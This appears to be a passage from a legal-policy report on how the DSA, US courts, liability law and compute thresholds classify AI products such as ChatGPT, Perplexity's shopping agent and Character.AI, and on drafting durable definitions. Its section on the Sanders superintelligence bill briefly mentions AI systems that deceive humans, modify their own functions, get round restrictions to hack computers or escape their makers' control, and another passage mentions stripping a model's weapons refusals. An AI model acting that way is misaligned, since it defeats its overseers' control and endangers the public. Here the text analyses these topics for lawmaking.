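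The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Hajdari reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million in the six months to March 2026. The figure includes anyone who used search at least once in a month, so a person who asks for 29 poems and one train time is a search user for that month. ChatGPT often selects automatically whether to search, and this can determine whether a person is counted.

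It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Stan, citing Politico, gives the example of a local election, where a request for the candidates' names should be covered but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. They also say that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and compare it with the designation of Snapchat. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, which suggests that it can designate only part of a product.

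The "related system" argument is the better one because the same model writes both kinds of answer, and a user can ask for a list of candidates and then ask whom to support in the next message. A risk assessment that covered only the lists would miss much of the risk to elections.

Designation as a search engine has little effect on who supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act. The AI Office supervises AI systems in designated search engines, but it was already generally in charge of ChatGPT because OpenAI also makes the model. Designation would matter more for a search chatbot that runs on another company's model, because supervision would move from a national authority to the AI Office.

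The designation could spare OpenAI some work. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a model inside a designated search engine meets the Act's corresponding duties by complying with the DSA's risk rules, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Election misinformation fits the DSA well, but help with building a biological weapon fits much less clearly, so OpenAI would be unwise to rely on the presumption for that risk.

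Researchers may gain the most if the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers a product, because the AI Act gives them no right to data. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law, told Jahangir that the DSA's right to data might conceivably extend to training data or model weights where researchers need them to identify systemic risks.

### Amazon and the shopping agent

Comet is a web browser from the American AI company Perplexity. It runs on the customer's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. If a customer logs in to Amazon and tells the Assistant to buy a cheap kettle, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

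Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the release. Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself in the *user-agent string*, the line of text a browser sends to identify the visiting software to a website, so that Amazon could block it. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant this way, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

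Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal law makes a person liable for intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, obtaining information from it and causing losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The parties disputed who was accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity needed Amazon's permission if the Assistant was acting for Perplexity, but had not accessed anything if the Assistant was the customer's tool.

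The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

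On appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout. It argued that no Perplexity computer had ever entered Amazon's servers and that software has no intent beyond its user's. Amazon replied that a browser only displays pages, while the Assistant acts by itself. It noted that Perplexity had said the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and argued that Perplexity's own servers sent the Assistant its instructions.

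The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, agreed with Perplexity on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). It reasoned first that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is neither. It then decided that the customer, not Perplexity, uses the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers, because only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The court did not count receiving screenshots and returning instructions as entry.

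The court also worried about the consequences for customers. The law is mainly criminal, so on Amazon's reading, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy a kettle might have been helping Perplexity commit a crime.

The ruling's weakest point is how much it depends on where the browser runs. Suppose a competitor offers the same service but runs the browser on its own servers, so that the customer's computer only displays the result. The customer would give the same order and receive the same kettle, but the competitor's computers would now contact Amazon's, so the main factual reason for the decision would no longer apply. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could, on other facts, control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers.

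*Control* is also ambiguous in this case. The customer chooses the goal and can stop the Assistant, but Perplexity's servers determine the steps. Attributing the visit to the customer is reasonable under an anti-hacking law, since the customer has an account and wants to shop. It would be a poor way to decide who pays if the Assistant places a mistaken order. The court did not decide that question, and noted that Perplexity might still be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws.

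In the EU, Perplexity would be the Assistant's provider under the AI Act, regardless of who counted as the visitor. A customer who used the Assistant to buy something for personal use, such as a kettle, would not be a deployer.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that Amazon cannot use computer-crime laws to keep out agents that run on a shopper's own machine. That is a fair guide to how other courts in the region are likely to rule, but the ruling is narrower. It concerned a temporary order, based on the evidence so far, and the judges stressed that they were not creating a legal regime for agents. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, but those bind its customers, so enforcing them could mean taking action against those customers.

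In August, Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit has gone back to the trial court, and there appears to be no final judgment yet.

### A companion app as a product

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer began using it in 2023, shortly after he turned 14, and later died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

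One of her claims was for *strict product liability*, under which the maker of a defective product can be liable for an injury even if it was not careless. The claim can succeed only if there is a product. Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* summarises the defence's arguments that the app's output was speech protected by the US Constitution or, alternatively, that the app was a service. The company also argued that software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

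On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let the claim proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She therefore considered Character.AI a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech.

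The same app can therefore be a product for one claim and not for another. It would be a product for a complaint that it lacked an age check, because that concerns its design, but not for a complaint that a character had expressed a bleak view of life, because that concerns an idea.

This distinction works well for a printed book, whose binding can be faulty without affecting the story, but less well for a language model, because its design produces the words. If a developer trains a model to agree with whatever users say, and it then agrees with a teenager in despair, the harm comes from both an expression and a design choice. The order's reasoning suggests that such a claim could proceed as a design claim, but a later court could easily disagree.

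Garcia's lawyers interpret the order more broadly. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), they describe the core issue as whether the large language model behind the characters is a defective product. But the order's passage on liability refers to the *app*, which in the AI Act's terms is the system, not the model inside it. A missing age check is a fault in the system, whatever model it uses.

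The order also came early in the case. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Garcia had not yet had to prove that the app was defective or that it caused the death. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories like this one may give false hope to people bringing such cases. The parties have since settled, so no appeals court will review the reasoning, and the order does not bind other judges.

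### Software under the EU's new liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product, so courts applying it will not have to decide whether software is tangible. Its recitals also mention AI systems. National laws implementing the directive cover products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026. The old directive continues to apply to earlier products.

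| Question | *Garcia* order | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Yes, for claims about the app's design | Yes, by definition |
| What falls outside? | Ideas and expressions in the app | Information, such as the content of an e-book |
| Does the maker have to be careless? | No, for strict liability claims | No |
| Legal force | One trial court's early ruling, in a case that settled | Binding on member states |

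The second row shows that the directive does not remove the hardest problem. Under its recitals, information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product, and a company could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. The better reading is that an answer is part of how the software behaves, because nobody wrote it before the user asked. A bad answer would then be evidence that the software is defective, much as a wrong turn is evidence of a fault in a self-driving car. No court has yet had the chance to decide this under the new rules.

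A family bringing a case like Garcia's in the EU over an app released in 2027 would have to show that the app did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Both death and medically recognised psychological harm count as damage. A court could order the company to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if the company refused.

The start date raises the question of when a changed product becomes a new one. Under the recitals, a product counts as reaching the market again when its maker substantially modifies it through an update, or when it changes substantially because it keeps learning. A companion app from 2024 could therefore come under the new law if its maker replaced the underlying model and the change was substantial, but minor bug fixes would leave it under the old law.

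The directive also helps determine who is liable for models derived from many others. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a merged model for fun would not be liable. A company that builds the merged model into a commercial app would be liable, even if the defect came from the merge.

### The facts that decided the category

| Product | Deciding fact | A change that might have altered the result |
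|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Its function: it searches the web | No web search, or a place inside a social network |
| Comet's Assistant | Control over the connection: only the customer's browser contacted Amazon | A browser on Perplexity's servers |
| Character.AI | The source of the alleged harm: the app's design | A claim about an idea that a character expressed |

ChatGPT's user numbers determined how strict its duties are under the DSA, but not its legal category. With 40 million search users, it would still have been a search engine, but with only the general duties.

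How a company offered its product had some influence on the product's legal category. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. How a company described its product mattered less. Character Technologies called its app a service, and Perplexity compared the Assistant to a human shopper, but that comparison did not make the Assistant a visitor in its own right.

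None of the three decisions depended on training compute or where the model came from. Judge Conway could have written the same order if Character Technologies had run its app on a distilled model or a merge of two models fine-tuned by third parties.

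## Ways of drafting definitions that survive technical change

A training method that needs less compute would not affect any of those three decisions but could quickly make the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold outdated. The threshold is easier to apply, though. A developer can check it against its own records, while Character Technologies had to wait for a judge to decide whether its app could count as a product.

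Lawyers call a provision like the compute threshold a *rule*, and one like "significant change" a *standard*. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive carefully is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that they differ mainly in when their content is decided. Legislators or regulators work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while courts and regulators work out what a standard requires afterwards, case by case. The more often the same question comes up, therefore, the more worthwhile a rule is.

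On this view, fine-tuning needs a rule because nobody could assess each of the more than 240,000 documented fine-tunes on Hugging Face. The most advanced models are few enough for a regulator to examine one by one, so a standard could work for them. But a rule saves effort only while its results make sense, and AI developers can change their methods within a year.

The four cases used to compare laws outside the EU are also a good test of drafting approaches. They are the software firm's light fine-tune on CVs (10^22 FLOP), a distilled student (2.5 × 10^23 FLOP), a merge of two separate models, and a recruiting agent. The base model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the merge's two parents took the same amount in total.

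### Thresholds that can move

Article 51 of the AI Act makes a fixed threshold more flexible by letting providers rebut the presumption and letting the Commission change the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware could be a reason to raise it, because it lets more companies exceed the threshold.

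A power to update a threshold helps only if somebody uses it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a temporary reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to define better technical conditions. More than a year later, Pistillo and Villalobos reported that the Secretary had not done so. The temporary threshold was still in place when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

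An early draft of California's SB 1047 contained a threshold that would have updated itself. The draft covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations *in 2024*. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance every year, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would perform as well as the 2024 model, and the draft would have covered it without amendment. The final version of the bill used a fixed number instead.

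Unlike the Californian draft, the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities becomes more demanding as the most advanced models improve. If the law is meant to stop people from getting help with a biological weapon, the draft makes more sense, because a model does not become safer when somebody releases a better one. However, the draft would have covered more companies every year, eventually including some quite small ones. Developers would also have had to predict, before training, how their models would score on benchmarks, which become useless once most models score close to 100%.

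Neither approach does much to regulate models that other people derive. The lightly fine-tuned model exceeds the EU's threshold, but the software firm is not its provider. The merged model also exceeds it, but it is unclear who its provider is. The distilled student is well below it. The Californian draft would have covered the student only if it performed as well as the 2024 models. Such a small model is unlikely to do so, but if it did, that would be a good reason to regulate it.

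### Four repairs to the compute count

Critics also object that thresholds encourage evasion. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a compute threshold gives providers a reason to keep models under it without making them less dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos propose countermeasures to four techniques that could help providers stay under a threshold. Most of these rely on estimates of how much compute a model would have needed without the technique.

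| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A detectable improvement from about 14.4% more compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Model reuse, including distillation | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, or divide the threshold by 10 |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
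| More computation during use | About 100 times less training compute | Convert the extra computation into training compute and add it |

The 15% rule was proposed for the American executive order, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. The EU already counts all of it. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%, so the rule would leave most of it out. Pistillo and Villalobos would add several rounds of fine-tuning together to stop developers from splitting one large job into small ones.

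The repair still creates a sudden jump in the counted total. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with 12% more, the actual total would be 1.008 × 10^26, but only the original 9 × 10^25 would count. With 16% more, the counted total would be 1.044 × 10^26. Some fine-tuning also achieves a lot with little compute. The paper cites UL2R, a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

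**Model reuse.** Besides distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos consider two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In *kickstarting*, a new model learns from already trained ones but can surpass them. In one experiment, a kickstarted model matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. *Reincarnation* reuses earlier models in other ways. It cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the previous model, but only 2 to 5 when the aim was to surpass it. Because the saving depends on the developer's aim, a single factor of ten looks even rougher.

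Of the two repairs for model reuse, only the first would cover the student in the test case, because its teacher is above the threshold. The second would lower the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP, but the student, at 2.5 × 10^23, would still be under it.

In **model expansion**, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP on a small model and 5 × 10^24 on the expanded one, for a total of 7 × 10^24. If expansion halves the compute needed, the result is as capable as a model trained from scratch with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's cumulative count includes both runs, but the total is still under the EU's threshold. The proposed threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover the model.

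The estimates behind this repair are weak. The 76% figure comes from an image-recognition model, and the same experiment found savings of 39% and 60% for two language models. All three models were tiny compared with those the thresholds are meant for. At the low end of the range, a saving of 20% would justify a threshold of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the cautious proposal.

Inference is the computation a model does when somebody uses it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than is efficient usually makes up for about 100 times less training. Most capabilities stop improving beyond that point, but in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to 1 million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training.

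In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would run efficiently on about 10^11 FLOP per request, but its developer uses 10^15. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), although it is four, and treat it as equivalent to 100 times more training compute. The model would then count as having used 10^26 FLOP, well over the EU threshold.

The unit of measurement is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. At two operations per parameter, a model with 50 billion parameters needs 10^11 FLOP to produce one token and about 10^14 to produce an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens. If the law compared the computation for a whole request with the efficient amount for one token, nearly every model would appear to use a thousand times too much. Agents make this worse, because one request from a recruiter can lead an agent to run its model thousands of times.

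Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that heavy inference may be too expensive to be a popular loophole, since the developer pays for it with every request. That was reasonable when they wrote, shortly after OpenAI released o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, but such models are now normal. They also accept that the repair would be hard to enforce in mathematics and programming, where even a model trained with 10^22 FLOP might count as a 10^26 model.

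It is also unclear how to adjust a threshold when a developer combines several techniques. If the reductions multiplied, distillation (a factor of 10), expansion (2) and inference (100) would together cut the compute needed by a factor of 2,000. Adjusted by that factor, the EU's threshold for systemic risk would fall to 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below its threshold for calling a model general-purpose. The reductions probably overlap, but legislators would need experiments on each combination to set the right number.

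### Technological neutrality

A law is *technologically neutral* if it does not favour one technical method over another. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the AI Act was neutral at first, because its definition of an AI system applied to any technique and its duties depended on the context of use. The compute thresholds for general-purpose models were a significant departure. Meyers et al. doubt that high compute is a sufficient or even a necessary sign of risk, especially as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve, and they recommend that the AI Office reconsider the thresholds.

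The paper is from CERRE, the Brussels think tank that also published Schnurr's work on substantial modification. Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop general-purpose models, were among the members that supported or contributed to it. Their involvement is a reason to read the recommendation carefully, but the objection is sound. For example, a neutral definition would give two identical student models the same compute total even if only one developer had published its synthetic training text.

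The Commission had largely conceded the point in its guidelines a few months earlier. It accepts that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but uses it because a provider can estimate it easily, even before training. That is a good reason where compute is only a first filter. The threshold for systemic risk can be overridden for models on either side of it, so it mainly determines which providers must contact the Commission first. The reason is weaker for the one-third test, because the Commission tells companies that modifiers become providers only if they exceed that threshold.

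Meyers and colleagues also want the law to be neutral about how companies divide the work, unless there is a good reason not to be, such as accountability. They think it can still be useful to make one company mainly responsible before release, to avoid duplicated paperwork. After release, every company involved should have to share whatever information the others need to deal with an incident.

The provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk currently has no duty to monitor it after release. If the student model in the test case started giving dangerous answers, the company that built a product on it might have to report the problem, but the Act would not require the two companies to inform each other. A general duty to share information would make it less important to decide exactly who is a provider. But it would help little with the merged model if the uploader is anonymous.

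### Definitions by function and capability

Some definitions avoid technical details by describing what a product is for. The Digital Services Act defines a search engine this way, and its definition was broad enough to cover ChatGPT without an amendment. Colorado's law also takes this approach, so it treats the fine-tuned recruiting assistant and the recruiting agent alike, and would still do so if the software firm replaced the model in either with a distilled or merged one.

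Definitions based on function require drafters to think of the right functions. Annex III of the AI Act omits programming, so a coding agent can fall outside the high-risk rules. Defining by function also works poorly for a general model, which has hundreds of functions at release and gains more as people build on it.

A definition by capability describes what a model or system can do, whatever its maker intends. It suits dangers such as cyberattacks, because a model that can break into a bank's computers is dangerous even if its maker sells it as a writing assistant. But drafters have to decide how much capability is enough. A draft Chinese law written by a group of scholars in 2024 avoided this problem by referring to foundation models that had reached "a certain level" of compute, parameters or use. Such wording will never go out of date, but nobody can comply with it until a regulator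 sets the level.

### The superintelligence bill

The most ambitious recent attempt at a capability definition is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It has not become law, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill is a useful example because it combines three drafting methods.

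The Sanders bill uses three kinds of definition. The first is based on capability. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second is a compute threshold. The bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. The third is a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", any one of which would make a system illegal.

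The definition of superintelligence seems to have become narrower during drafting. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Today's leading models arguably meet that description. The reference to easy modification would have made the developer of an open-weight model consider what others could do with light fine-tuning, which most laws do not require.

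It is still hard to test whether a system beats humans in *most* domains, because the answer depends on how one divides the domains and whether one compares the system with an average person or an expert. A system could beat a typical adult at 80 of 100 tasks but the best specialists at only 30.

The list of precursors has attracted the strongest criticism. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, the first being the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to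 hack into computers, which is also on the list. By their account, the bill would outlaw models that people already use.

Some of the other traits may be broader still. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three of them as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Almost any language model can deceive people, since it can bluff in poker or write a convincing fake email. An office agent that edits its own saved instructions might be modifying its functions. If a court read these traits literally, the list would cover many ordinary models as well as the most advanced ones.

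In the test cases, fine-tuning the base model on CVs would not remove its ability to help with AI research, so the software firm would be developing and possessing a prohibited system, and the supermarket chain would be deploying one. The recruiting agent would be prohibited for the same reason. The student model and the merged model would be illegal if they had kept any of the listed abilities. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and Reason points out that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A vague standard is much harder to defend with penalties this severe than when the worst outcome is an order to write more documentation.

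The sponsors answer in part that the breadth is intentional. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of medical breakthroughs. Sanders said it would be irresponsible to let companies advance their products if their leaders admit they are losing control. If current models are close to something uncontrollable, a law that exempted all of them would come too late. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have supported the bill for similar reasons.

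This is a reasonable case for stopping development at the current level, but it does not explain why a shop should not be allowed to use an existing model. Casar's assurance does not help much either, because a bill can spare narrow medical software and still ban every general chatbot. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously, called for "a more measured approach".

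The sponsors could fix much of this without giving up their aim. The bill could ban only systems whose listed abilities clearly exceed those of any model on the market on a given date, much as the draft of SB 1047 used 2024 as its reference year. It could also set a minimum level for each ability, such as completing a certain share of a laboratory's research tasks without human help. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" limited to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The new bill would need to define that term, which according to Reason appears only once in the current bill and is not defined there.

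### Comparing a change with the first assessment

Another approach is to start from a product that has already been assessed and ask whether a change has created new risks. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification and the United States' rules on medical devices both work this way. Since 2022, American law has allowed a device maker to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again.

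In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release a new version only if it still detects at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed test set. A version that meets this threshold can go to hospitals without a new application. A version that also looks for tumours needs a new application because it has a new use.

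The plan remains useful when the technology changes because the 92% limit applies to any method of retraining. The FDA can also refuse an overly broad plan before anyone relies on it, which addresses the main weakness of the AI Act's version. Most providers of high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III assess themselves, so a vendor could try to write a plan that covers almost any future model. However, having a regulator read every plan is slow and expensive, and may be feasible only for products as dangerous as medical devices.

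The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds examples to a general test. Under its recitals, new icons or languages in a program's interface should not usually count as a substantial modification. A new input field might, because an attacker could use it to send malicious data. A small company can compare its own update with these cases more easily than it can interpret a phrase such as "affects compliance".

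Examples in guidance are also quick to update. The Commission could add one on a student model trained through an API and another on a merge of two fine-tuned models. These would settle more disputes than another attempt to define "model". But a company whose case falls between two examples will still have to guess, and examples of old products can mislead people about new ones.

A change test compares a system with an earlier assessment, and three of the four test cases may not have one. The base model has never had a conformity assessment as a recruiting tool, so the fine-tuned assistant has no baseline. The student is a new product, not a changed version of its teacher. The merge has two parents, and either could be the starting point. The approach works best for the recruiting agent after the firm has assessed it, when the firm wants to update the agent's model or give it a new tool.

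### Duties on companies

Legislators can avoid many of these questions by regulating large developers as companies. For example, California's required safety framework covers all of a large developer's frontier models, so nobody has to decide whether two versions from one training run are one model or two. The superintelligence bill goes further and, according to Stan, would require any company that builds or sells advanced AI after the pause to have a charter from the new department.

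This approach works particularly well for activities inside a laboratory. A developer that trains a huge teacher model, keeps it private and sells only a small student still has the same staff and security, and a regulator that supervises the company can ask about the teacher directly. A change in training methods does not alter the company's duties, because they do not depend on any one model's compute.

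A company-based law still has to define which companies it covers. A revenue threshold alone would include a supermarket chain with sales of €10 billion that fine-tunes one model on CVs. California avoids this by covering only companies that have also trained a frontier model, but that brings back the threshold of 10^26 operations and its problems. Spending on AI research would be a better trigger. A threshold of $1 billion a year, for example, would exclude the supermarket chain but cover a laboratory that spends that much and has hardly any revenue. Companies would then argue about which salaries and chips count as research.

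The bigger weakness is that dangerous models do not always come from large companies. Such a law would not cover the software firm, the company that made the student model or the person who merged two models. This matters little for a recruiting assistant, but much more if a small group downloads the base model and removes its refusals to help with weapons, because supervising the original developer cannot undo that. The law could require the developer to consider such changes before publishing the weights, but it would then still have to define a derivative.

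### Combining rules and standards

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom described the central question as whether to regulate by cost and compute or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors" (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos). Legislators can combine the two approaches, using rules based on cost and compute for the easy cases at either end and a standard based on actual risks for those in between.

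For modified models, such a law might exempt anyone who uses less than 1% of the original compute, keeps the model's safeguards and does not give it a more dangerous use. Someone who removed a model's refusals would therefore not be exempt, however little compute they used. The law would make anyone who uses more than a third of that compute a provider, as the Commission does now. Between these limits, the modifier would have to consider whether the risk had changed, the more demanding part of Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test. The software firm used less than 0.01% of the original compute, so it could confirm within an hour that it was exempt.

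Merging needs a separate rule because it uses almost no compute, however capable the resulting model is. The simplest rule would make whoever publishes a merged model commercially its provider, with duties limited to naming the parent models and testing the merged one. Distillation is harder to write a rule for because a regulator cannot tell from a student model's weights which teacher model it was trained from. A capability test is probably the only test that would classify student models fairly, but it is also the most expensive to run.

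The numbers would still need regular review. A fixed schedule, like California's annual review, is better than a power to review that a regulator can leave unused, but the law should ideally also specify what happens if nobody acts. For example, a threshold could expire after three years unless the regulator publishes reasons for keeping it. That would put pressure on the regulator, but it could leave companies without any threshold if the regulator was late.

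| Approach | Light fine-tune | Distilled model | Merge | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold, as in Article 51 | Over the threshold, but the firm is not the provider | Under the threshold | Over the threshold, with no clear provider | Base model's developer has the model duties |
| Compute threshold with the repairs by Pistillo and Villalobos | Too little fine-tuning to count | Covered because of its teacher, or outside if the threshold is only divided by ten | No specific repair | Long runs could add to the model's count |
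| Performance compared with 2024 models, as in the SB 1047 draft | Covered if it still performs as well | Covered only if it performs as well | Covered only if it performs as well | Depends on the base model |
| Function, as in Colorado | Covered | Depends on its use | Depends on its use | Covered |
| Listed capabilities, as in the superintelligence bill | Probably banned | Banned if it kept a listed capability | Banned if it has a listed capability | Probably banned |
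| Comparison with a first assessment, as for medical devices | Works only if somebody assessed the original for this use | New product, so no comparison | Two possible starting points | Works well for updates after the first assessment |
| Duties on large developers | Firm is outside | Outside, unless a large developer made it | Outside, unless a large developer made it | Firm is outside |
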